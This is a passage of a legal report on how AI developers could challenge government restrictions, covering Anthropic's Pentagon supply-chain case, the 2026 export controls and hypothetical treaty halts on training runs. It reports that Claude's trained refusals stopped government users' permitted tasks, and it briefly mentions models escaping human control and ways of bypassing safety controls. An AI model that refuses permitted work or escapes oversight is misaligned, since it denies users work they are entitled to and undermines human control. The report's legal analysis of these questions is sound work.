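The majority began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. More than once, this training had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also thought the exchange about the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Media reports in the file connected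 it with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the opinion. Anthropic suggested that the exchange had been a misunderstanding.

Much depended on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 Act. Anthropic argued that it must mean something hostile because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. The majority gave it a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange or control with skill, and held that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation is from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Under the majority's reading, a company that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply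 chain risk even if its intentions are good.

Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote "kill switch" did not help it much. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. This is a fair point, because AI models go out of date quickly. Lin had relied on the Pentagon's testing of each new version, and the government had given her no evidence that the tests would miss anything. The majority in Washington did not make the Pentagon investigate so closely, and accepted that Hegseth could break completely with Anthropic without first examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive.

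The free speech claim failed too. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She used the majority's methods of interpretation, along with the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She thought the law did not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. In her view, the majority's definition makes such a contractor a definite risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce them. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the same label.

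Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better, since "sabotage" and "maliciously" would add little if any deliberate change to a product were enough. The majority can point out that when Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, it presumably meant to cover more people than section 3252, which it had limited to adversaries eight years earlier. But covering more people does not necessarily mean that an innocent act is enough.

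### Notice after the decision

The 2018 Act normally requires the Pentagon to tell a company about a proposed exclusion and let it respond before the exclusion is final. If the head of the agency determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he may temporarily delay the notice, but he must give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent problem.

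Hegseth used the exception. Anthropic learned of the exclusion on 4 March, and on 19 March the Pentagon sent a further notice with its supporting material. The company objected, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision. Anthropic then filed a second petition in the D.C. Circuit, this time against the June refusal. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes this petition as a protective step. The court joined the two cases.

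Anthropic argued that nothing had been urgent enough to justify skipping the earlier notice. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any breach of the statute was harmless because the company had since made its case and lost. On the constitutional claim, the majority held that due process allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards, given the need to move quickly. The majority gave weight to the prompt notice, the reasons that came with it and the company's fair opportunity to contest them afterwards.

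Anthropic received a reasonable amount of procedure by the standards of the sanctions cases. It had the Pentagon's material within about two weeks of the first notice, whereas Kadi waited seven years for a summary of reasons. CCIA says Henderson's dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of the statute, so it seems that no judge on the panel wrote in favour of the due process claim.

The reasoning about harmless error is less satisfactory. If an official decides first and later rejects the company's objections, his rejection counts as proof that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. But an official who has publicly called his decision final is unlikely to reverse it three months later, and he might have listened more carefully before he announced it. Anthropic made a similar complaint in July. According to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process*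 (2026), the company called the June decision cursory and contradictory, and objected that the Pentagon now claimed the decision did not depend on any particular view of Anthropic's access to Claude after deployment. If so, the Pentagon had answered the company's best technical argument by saying it was no longer relevant.

The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the timetable. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model in the meantime. A slow removal may be unavoidable when people depend on a system, but a fortnight's notice at the start would have taken less than a tenth of that period.

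Lin had taken the stricter view of urgency in August. She contrasted the designation with a freeze on terrorist funds, which advance notice would defeat. Notice to Anthropic carried no such risk, since the Pentagon decides when a new version of Claude goes into use. The government also had no secrecy to protect, because it had filed its entire record in public. In her view, notice would also have let Anthropic correct the mistake about its access to running models before the Pentagon relied on it.

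She drew heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days before hers. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a technology firm, on a public list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that, unless the government shows a particular need for speed, it must first disclose the unclassified material and let the company rebut it in writing, much as the same court had required in *Ralls*. The court had found only procedural errors, so it sent the designation back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, and Hesai gained less than Anthropic did in San Francisco.

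### Why the two courts disagreed

The difference comes partly from the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has the narrower definition, but held that they did not control a case under the 2018 Act. A judge could hold, without contradiction, that Anthropic is not an adversary intent on subversion and that it does "manipulate" Claude in the neutral sense of the word.

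The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a ban across the federal government and an order that would have cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to defence. These measures went so far beyond protecting military computers that punishment was a natural explanation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision. By the time that court ruled, the Pentagon had also heard and answered the company's objections.

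None of this explains why the courts disagreed about motive. Both considered the same dispute in the same weeks of February and March. Lin concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic criticised the government in public, while the majority in Washington concluded that he had acted because it refused a contract term. Lin's account better explains the language of the announcements, but the timing of the ultimatum supports the majority's account, since Hegseth had expressly tied the threat to the contract before the company publicly refused.

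The judges also differed on deference. CCIA notes that the majority spoke of owing "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments. Lin agreed in principle, but she checked whether the technical claims behind the assessment were true. After the May hearing, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao had questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth at all. In a case that depends on how a model works, a developer's chances may therefore depend on how willing the judge is to examine the engineering.

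### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings and with Lin's ruling.

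The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with the San Francisco court both make a rehearing more likely.

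The government had appealed Lin's first injunction in April, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, but Lin's ruling bars it from using section 3252 as it did in March. Even on an expedited schedule, Anthropic waited more than six months for its first full ruling in Washington.

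### The June export controls

On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both. News of a lawsuit over the directive followed on 24 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Press accounts differ on whether the government explained the directive. This matters legally because a company that has not received even the unclassified reasons has a strong procedural complaint under *Ralls* and the *Hesai* ruling. It would also need to know the reasons to show that officials had misunderstood what a model can do.

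An order that leads a developer to withdraw named models is closer to a halt than the March designations were, although export controls restrict who may receive a technology and do not forbid training it. The episode lasted eighteen days. Lin had acted fast in granting her first injunction, and that took seventeen. Federal courts do not normally rule on a dispute that is already over, so a government can impose a short restriction and lift it before a judge examines the evidence. The developer still loses that time.

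### Suits that ask a court to order a halt

Other claimants have sued to have a halt imposed. Florida filed such a suit in September 2026, and four nonprofits filed another in November.

These claimants have a harder task than a government agency that orders a halt itself, because they must prove the case for an injunction, while an agency only has to defend its decision, often under a deferential standard. The test that Lin applied to Anthropic gives an idea of what federal courts require. The claimant must show an injury that cannot be undone or repaired with money. The judge then considers which side would suffer more and whether an injunction would harm the public interest.

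Anthropic could point to a label the government had already given it and to customers already looking for other suppliers. Someone who fears what an AI system might do, by contrast, has to prove a harm that has not yet happened, against a developer that knows the system far better. Without an official finding to review, the judge would also have to choose between the two sides' experts on the central question of whether the system is too dangerous to continue.

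## Whether a developer could overturn an AI halt finding

No court has ruled on a halt finding, because no international body can issue one. The closest precedents are cases in which someone challenged a government for carrying out an international decision, or a company disputed that it threatened national security.

| Case | What the claimant challenged | Standard of review | What decided the case | Remedy |
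|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NRDC v. EPA*, US, 2006 | Permits for a pesticide | Whether a treaty meeting's decisions are enforceable law | They were political commitments | None |
| *Medellín*, US, 2008 | Texas's refusal to follow an international judgment | Whether the treaty is self-executing | Congress had passed no statute | None |
| *Kadi I*, EU, 2008 | EU regulation that froze his funds | Full review, in principle | No reasons and no hearing | Annulment, after a delay of up to three months |
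| *Abdelrazik*, Canada, 2009 | Refusal of an emergency passport | Government must justify limits on a citizen's right to come home | No evidence for the refusal | Order to bring him home |
| *Ahmed*, Britain, 2010 | Treasury orders freezing assets | Whether Parliament had clearly authorised them | Vague wording in a 1946 Act | Immediate loss of the orders' legal force |
| *Kadi v. Geithner*, US, 2012 | Treasury's refusal to delist him | "Arbitrary" or "capricious" | A file of more than 2,800 pages | None |
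| *Nada*, Strasbourg, 2012 | Swiss enforcement of a travel ban | Whether Switzerland had used its latitude | Neglect of his age, health and location | Finding of a violation |
| *Kadi II*, EU, 2013 | His relisting by the Commission | Authority must prove one sufficient reason | No allegation justified the listing | Annulment |
| *Ralls*, US, 2014 | Presidential order to sell wind farms | Whether the procedure was fair | No access to unclassified evidence | A new hearing |
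| *Al-Dulimi*, Strasbourg, 2016 | Swiss confiscation order | National courts must rule out arbitrariness | Swiss courts had refused to examine the listing | Finding of a violation |
| *Shvidler*, Britain, 2025 | British asset freeze | Proportionality, with a wide margin for ministers | The margin | None |
| *Anthropic*, San Francisco, August 2026 | Pentagon designation and two announcements | Deference, after a check of the technical claims | No basis to suspect sabotage; punishment for speech | Permanent injunction |
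| *Anthropic*, Washington, September 2026 | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Greater deference | Broad reading of the statute | None |

Claimants mostly won where the authority had shown them no evidence, had none itself or had acted without clear power. But none of these judgments forced a government to stop enforcing a binding UN decision. The EU relisted Kadi before the first annulment took effect, and an EU regulation still covered the UN-listed men who won in *Ahmed*. The UN delisted Kadi, Nada and Al-Dulimi before any government had to choose between obeying a court and obeying the Security Council. A developer would be asking for more than these claimants got, because it would want to resume training while the international finding still stood.

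### What the proposals offer a developer

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent AI far more capable than humans until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans every training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body could then pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it considered it safe to continue.

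The pause power resembles a halt finding, but most of the restriction would come from the fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 100,000 of these chips would reach the limit in under three hours. At two dollars an hour per chip, that would cost less than 600,000 dollars, so the computing costs of a pause in a permitted run would rarely justify a lawsuit. A company that wanted a larger run would have to challenge the limit itself.

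The articles on training and disputes give developers no appeal. Only a state can raise a concern about how another state applies the agreement. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. If that doesn't resolve it, the dispute goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which can veto the technical body's decisions. An American or Chinese developer could therefore lobby its own government for a veto, but a French developer would have to persuade another government that has a seat.

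*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar rules, but its council of fifteen states decides by majority without vetoes, so the United States could lose a vote. States may appeal against "excessive delays" in approving a run, but the draft provides no appeal against a pause. The closest it comes to giving companies a right is letting researchers and organisations ask the agency to clarify which research it restricts.

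Both drafts would also leave many ministries short of evidence. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it decides that the run violates the treaty. A lawful run can still be paused, so the ministry that enforces the pause might never see the results that led to it. Scher and colleagues would send everything to the United States and China, but other states might receive only a summary of the tests. A German ministry could then have as little evidence as the European Commission had in Kadi's second case.

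*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that relies more on testing. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models, would audit every model above a computing threshold. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The proposal lists no appeal for developers, but they might have a stronger case in their national courts because the institutes are national bodies. If Britain's institute made the finding about a model trained in Britain, the developer could challenge the institute directly, and the government could hardly argue that it was only carrying out a foreign decision.

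Governments have so far asked for much less. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, urges UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Finland and Norway brought together the signatories, who include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain and Singapore and the President of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France. The call does not propose any power to order a halt, so a ministry that halted a training run after such a meeting would be making its own choice, and a court could review that choice without worrying about a breach of international law.

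### How a halt differs from a terrorist listing

People have a much weaker claim to be heard about general rules than about decisions that single them out. A UN listing names a person, while a treaty on AI would more likely set a threshold that applies to everyone. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Londoner v. Denver* (1908) that landowners whom the city charged for paving their street must have a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that a company had no right to a hearing on a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. Similarly, the EU need not hear each affected company before it passes general legislation, and a company that wants to challenge such legislation directly usually has to show that it is "individually" concerned.

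A developer would therefore be unlikely to get a hearing on where the threshold should be. It would have a stronger claim to one on whether its own model has crossed the threshold, because that decision, like the paving charge, depends on facts about one company. What the developer could dispute at the hearing depends on what the threshold measures. If it is a quantity of computing, the developer can dispute little beyond the count, but if it is a capability, the developer can challenge the choice of tests, how the testers ran them and what the scores mean.

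Both MIRI-style drafts allow officials to halt a class of runs instead of a named one, and officials could try to avoid hearings this way. This would work if the class were real, but probably not if it contained a single company, judging by *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The Treasury had used an order that Parliament approved to bar Britain's financial sector from dealing with an Iranian bank, and it argued that such legislation required no prior hearing. A majority of the UK Supreme Court treated the order as aimed at one company and held that the bank should have had a chance to comment first.

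The evidence would also be different, because a developer could run the tests again. That should make the procedure fairer but would not necessarily settle the argument. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which changing a prompt's wording can significantly alter a model's score. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A developer's lawyers would concentrate on the gap between passing a test and being dangerous, since a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

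The conditional treaty could also reverse the burden of proof, because the institutes could require a "safety case", in which the developer shows that the risk is below a set level. In *Kadi II* the burden lay on the authority, but the reasons for that are much weaker for a product. Drug companies have to show that their medicines are safe before they sell them, and few people see this as an accusation of wrongdoing.

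A developer also has less to lose than a person, because it has property and a right to a fair procedure but no health or family life for a halt to damage. However, it can afford better lawyers than most people on a sanctions list, and it may be able to train its models elsewhere.

### A 90-day halt on one company

Suppose a treaty body finds that a model in training has crossed the treaty's capability threshold, and the treaty obliges members to stop the run for 90 days. If the company has 100,000 chips, at an assumed cost of $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over the 90 days. The loss would be smaller if the company could use the chips to run its existing models, and larger if competitors overtook it in the meantime.

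Assume also that the European Union, Britain, the United States and China have all joined the treaty, which is separate from the UN Charter. The company's chips are in each of these jurisdictions in turn, and an authority there issues an order naming the company.

### The European Union and the AI Act

The EU already has a power that resembles a halt. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. Before any request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission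 can make binding any commitments the provider offers there. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Providers also have some procedural protection. Where needed, they have the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, according to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces with *Article 94*. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

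None of this would stop the training run in the example. The rules cover providers that place models on the EU market, as the European Commission explains in its guidance, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Article 93 does not mention training. The Commission might be able to act against an older model the company had already released, but the EU would need new legislation to act against an unreleased one.

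If the EU passed a regulation that named the company, the company could sue in the General Court, wherever it had its headquarters. If a national ministry issued the order, the company would start in that country's courts, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice but could not annul an EU measure themselves. The company could rely on its right to be heard, its right to property and its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects separately. Freedom of expression would add little. The right to be heard is the strongest of these grounds, because losing the use of some chips for 90 days is a mild interference with property and business compared with a freeze that lasted eleven years.

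On the facts, the company would want the *Kadi II* test, under which the authority has to substantiate its reasons. The authority would prefer the approach in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In that case, the EU had withdrawn its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban, even though a scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. It held that the EU may act before the science is settled, as long as the risk is not purely hypothetical, and that judges should look only for manifest errors in a complex scientific assessment.

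*Pfizer* seems the better guide for a halt, since both involve a product whose danger is uncertain. But it would help an authority only if it had some scientific evidence to show the judges, as the EU had on virginiamycin.

The company would also need interim relief, because Kadi's second case took about nineteen months in the General Court. The court's president can suspend a measure if the claimant has a plausible case and faces serious and irreparable harm, and the balance of interests favours suspension. Financial loss rarely qualifies unless it threatens the company's survival or permanently damages its market position. A developer that can pay for 100,000 chips would struggle to show that its survival is at risk. It might argue that a 90-day delay would permanently damage its position in such a fast-moving industry, but Pfizer failed to get the antibiotic ban suspended, partly because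 public health outweighed its commercial losses.

The company could continue the case after the halt ended and claim damages. To win damages, it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. Past claimants have not done well. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the EU had wrongly sanctioned, claimed several million euros and received 50,000.

### Britain

The United Nations Act 1946 applies only to Security Council decisions, so the British government would need another statute to enforce this treaty. If it stretched an old power to cover the halt, the company could use the argument that succeeded in *Ahmed*. If Parliament had passed a clear new Act, the company could not use that argument and would have to show that the ministry had acted unfairly or irrationally, or had interfered disproportionately with its property. It could not rely on the EU Charter's separate freedom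 to conduct a business, which no longer applies in Britain after Brexit.

Any company named in the order could bring the case. Judges would decide for themselves whether the procedure had been fair, but after *Shvidler* they would allow ministers a wide margin on whether the halt was justified. The company's best argument on the merits might come from *Bank Mellat*. The court in that case objected to the lack of a hearing, and a narrower majority also objected that the Treasury had singled out one bank for a risk that other banks shared. A developer could make the same complaint if a rival's model had similar test scores and was still in training, though the treaty body could answer it by testing both models.

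When deciding on interim relief, an English judge weighs the harm each side would suffer if the temporary decision turned out to be wrong. Judges usually give considerable weight to the public interest in enforcing a safety measure until the trial, and a company that wins a suspension may have to promise compensation if it later loses. The High Court can hear an urgent case within weeks, so the company might get a full ruling before the 90 days ran out. Even if the judge found the order defective, the 2022 Act on judicial review would allow the judge to leave it in place while the ministry corrected it.

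In Britain, a company is not entitled to compensation just because an order against it was unlawful. The company would also have to show something more, such as a breach of its Convention rights. Bank Mellat sued for its losses after winning its challenge, and the government settled in 2019.

### The United States

In the United States, the company would first ask which statute authorised the order. After *Medellín*, the treaty alone would probably not be enough, and the emergency powers Act is poorly suited to a domestic training run. If the president acted anyway, the company could cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Court ruled 55 days after the seizure, so American courts can settle a question of presidential power within 90 days if they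 treat it as urgent.

If Congress had passed a statute for the purpose, the company would have to rely on weaker grounds:

- *Hearing.* Under *Ralls* the company could demand notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Unless the government could show real urgency, it should get these before the halt.
- *Property.* The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), however, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. A 90-day halt is unlikely to be one.
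- *Speech.* In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Stopping a computation because of its danger is a different matter from censoring a text, and judges would probably treat the halt as a rule about conduct. A claim of retaliation like Anthropic's would also be harder to make if foreign experts had applied a threshold fixed in advance.
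- *Business.* American courts have given almost no protection to a general freedom to do business since the 1930s.

The court would then ask whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or capricious, given the file before it. An agency that had obtained the test results and considered the company's objections would probably win, while one that had merely forwarded the treaty body's conclusion might well lose.

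Anthropic's two cases show how unpredictable interim relief can be. Judge Lin granted it seventeen days after the company sued, by which time the hypothetical halt would have cost about 82 million dollars. The D.C. Circuit refused it after thirty days, by which time the cost would have reached 144 million dollars. The refusal was only four pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but its judgment came 200 days after Anthropic filed, more than twice the length of the hypothetical halt.

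The company would have a better chance of showing irreparable harm, one part of the test for an injunction, in the United States than in Europe. The US government is largely immune from claims for damages, so the company could probably never recover the 432 million dollars, and federal courts sometimes treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable harm. The company would still have to persuade the judge that resuming the run was safe enough.

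### China

A company in China can sue an authority under the Administrative Litigation Law. On paper the law is quite favourable to claimants. The authority has to prove that its decision was lawful, and a court can revoke a decision that lacks sufficient evidence, breaks the required procedure or is obviously inappropriate.

But Article 13 bars courts from accepting suits over "state acts" in fields such as national defence and foreign affairs. The Supreme People's Court has defined these as acts that bodies such as the State Council, China's cabinet, carry out in the name of the state. A halt that the State Council ordered to fulfil a treaty with the United States would very likely count. The company would have a slightly better argument if an ordinary regulator had issued the order under a domestic AI rule, but a judge could still connect the order to the treaty. Article 13 also bars suits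 against decisions of general application, so the company could not challenge the threshold directly.

If a court did accept the case, the order would normally stay in force until judgment. A judge can suspend it to prevent irreparable losses, but only if suspension would not harm the national or public interest. Courts ordinarily have six months to decide a case at first instance, twice the length of the halt. The company could not rely on constitutional rights to property or speech, because Chinese courts do not strike down government measures for violating the constitution. In practice, it would have to persuade officials, much as Kadi had to find a government to plead for him in 2002.

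### Harm that a later judgment cannot undo

In 2008 the EU's judges temporarily kept Kadi's assets frozen so that he could not move them. The equivalent danger with AI is that the company could finish training the model. If the model can then escape human control or help someone build a weapon, a later judgment in the government's favour would be of little use. A released model may be impossible to recall once other people have copied it.

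The developer's loss is also partly irreversible, since no court can give it back 90 days. But most of that loss is commercial, and the potential loss on the other side is far larger. If the feared disaster would cost a trillion dollars, a halt that reduced the chance of it by about one in 2,300 would be worth 432 million dollars. Few test results would be precise enough to show whether the reduction was larger or smaller than that.

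Judges do not usually make this calculation openly, and there is good reason to be wary of it. An official can justify almost any restriction by naming a large enough catastrophe, and the company cannot prove that the probability is zero, so courts require some evidence that the danger is real, as they did in *Pfizer*. Once a government has produced that evidence, few judges seem likely to let the run continue while the parties argue about the details. The dispute over interim relief would therefore depend mainly on whether the government had credible test results of its own or was relying only on the treaty body's assertion.

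### If only some courts can lift a halt

On this analysis, an American court is the most likely of the four to let training resume within the 90 days, especially if the president had acted without a clear statute. A Chinese court is the least likely. Suppose the treaty body halted training at one company in each country on the same day, and an American judge suspended the order after seventeen days, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic. The American company would gain 73 days on its Chinese rival. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept that and might lift its own halt in response. An interim order about one company could therefore end the halt in both countries before any court had examined whether either model was dangerous.

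The United States would also be in breach of the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn the United States without US consent. But each member could take "Protective Actions" against forbidden AI development without asking the council, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort, so except in urgent cases a state should first try milder steps such as sanctions. A run that lacked authorisation and exceeded the computing limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a judge had allowed it for purely procedural reasons. Government lawyers would certainly raise these consequences in court, which would make a judge more reluctant to grant relief.

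Developers would also have a reason to train in countries whose courts are quick to suspend government orders. A company that expected a halt could rent computing power in such a country and copy its unfinished model there if training was halted elsewhere. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires fourteen days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but a company renting chips already in place would not need to move any. The draft's monitoring of chip use might detect the new training run, but whether the host country could then stop it would depend on its judges.

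The EU has less of this problem internally, because an annulment by its courts applies in all 27 member states. If the halt rested on separate national orders, an Irish court might suspend Ireland's order while a German court upheld Germany's, and the company could resume training in Ireland.

China could fairly ask why it should join a treaty if a judge could let American companies resume work while Chinese companies had to wait for their government to relent. American negotiators could reply that the Chinese government might quietly ignore a halt, and that no independent court there would make it comply. Inspectors could detect a run that continued in secret, but they could do no more than report an American injunction.

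## Procedural safeguards that would help a halt finding withstand review

A judge has less reason to lift a halt if the government can produce test results, specific reasons and the record of a fair hearing. A treaty could require these from the start. The closest existing text is a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of an AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out who must do what and by when, although the bill does not deal with international findings.

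### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is original to this report and does not come from any treaty draft or bill. Day 0 is the day of the finding, and the halt lasts 90 days in total, as in the example of the company with 100,000 chips.

| Day | Step | Ruling behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | The international body publishes its threshold and test method | *Ahmed*, on clear legal authority |
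| 0 | The body issues the finding, and the national authority orders a provisional halt without warning | *Kadi I*, on surprise |
| 3 | The developer receives specific reasons | *Kadi II* |
| 5 | The authority receives the evidence file, and the developer receives the part it may see | *Kadi II* and *Ralls* |
| 10 | A judge confirms or lifts the provisional halt | *Al-Dulimi*, on preventing arbitrariness |
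| 15 | The developer replies and submits its own tests | *Kadi II* and *Ralls* |
| 18 | An independent reviewer hears both sides | *Kadi I*, on the right to be heard |
| 25 | The reviewer reports, after repeating the disputed tests | *Kadi II*, on the Ombudsperson's limits |
| 28 | The authority gives a reasoned final decision | *Kadi II* |
| 30 | The provisional halt lapses if there is no decision | Judge Keller's proposed deadline in *Al-Dulimi* |
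| 90 | The final halt expires unless the authority renews it on tests run since day 60 | *Kadi II*, on old evidence |

Four weeks from finding to decision is fast compared with the UN Ombudsperson, who has recently needed more than a year. The FRONTIER Act allows up to 45 days for a provisional order and another 90 for a final one, so a halt could last 135 days before the secretary had to renew it. A developer could take longer to reply if it agreed to extend the provisional halt by the same number of days.

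### From the threshold to the first reasons

Publishing a test method would help a government in court because it gives the judge something definite to check and makes a claim of retaliation harder to sustain. No court in these cases has demanded a published method as such, and *Ahmed* concerned vague powers. Similarly, if the secretary has published relevant methods, the FRONTIER Act requires a final order to include a technical assessment that applies them.

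The computing threshold will need updating. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model, and that better algorithms make models trained with the same amount of computing more capable over time, so they would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. A body that lowered a threshold and applied it the same day to a training run already under way would risk a lawsuit, so it should give some notice before a change applies.

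The risk that the developer might copy the model abroad won't justify halting without warning in every case. If inspectors already control the data centre and can see any large transfer, a few days' notice would do no harm, and a judge who thought like Judge Lin would ask why the company had not received it. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept notice after the decision, but a government can't count on getting those judges. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary who skips the warning must explain in writing why the danger is too close to allow one, and must serve that explanation with the order. The order could also stop only the training run and let the company keep using the chips to run its existing models, which would reduce its loss considerably.

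The American export controls of June 2026 show what goes wrong when a government keeps its reasons private. The commerce secretary's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company cut off all its customers' access to the models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government published neither the order nor its reasons for it. Anthropic said the concern was about ways of bypassing the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that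 the silence encouraged speculation that officials were targeting the company, and urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat and what would remove it. The controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

A halt order should specify the model, the test, the score, the threshold and the conditions for lifting the halt. Those conditions matter more for a developer than they did for Kadi, because a developer can retrain its model once it knows what to fix, while Kadi could not change what he had allegedly done in 1992.

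### The file, the hearing and the reviewer

EU courts let an authority rely only on evidence it had when it decided, so the file has to reach the ministry well before day 28. The UN has a partial model for this. From December 2006, the Security Council asked states that proposed a listing to mark which parts of their case the listed person could see and which parts other interested states could have on request, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in its 2013 judgment. But the proposing state could mark very little for release. An AI treaty could keep the marking but require the body to send the full test results to every member that must enforce the halt. If the body didn't send them, the provisional halt would lapse on day 30.

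The drawback of that rule is that some findings might rest partly on one government's intelligence, for example about a secret training run, and that government could refuse to share it more widely. The body would then have to prove its case by other means, such as an inspection, or accept that the halt would be hard to defend in some countries.

The FRONTIER Act's hearing rules are generous to the developer on evidence but weak on independence. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary also decides the outcome and may choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Justice Zinn criticised a similar arrangement at the UN, where the accuser was also the judge.

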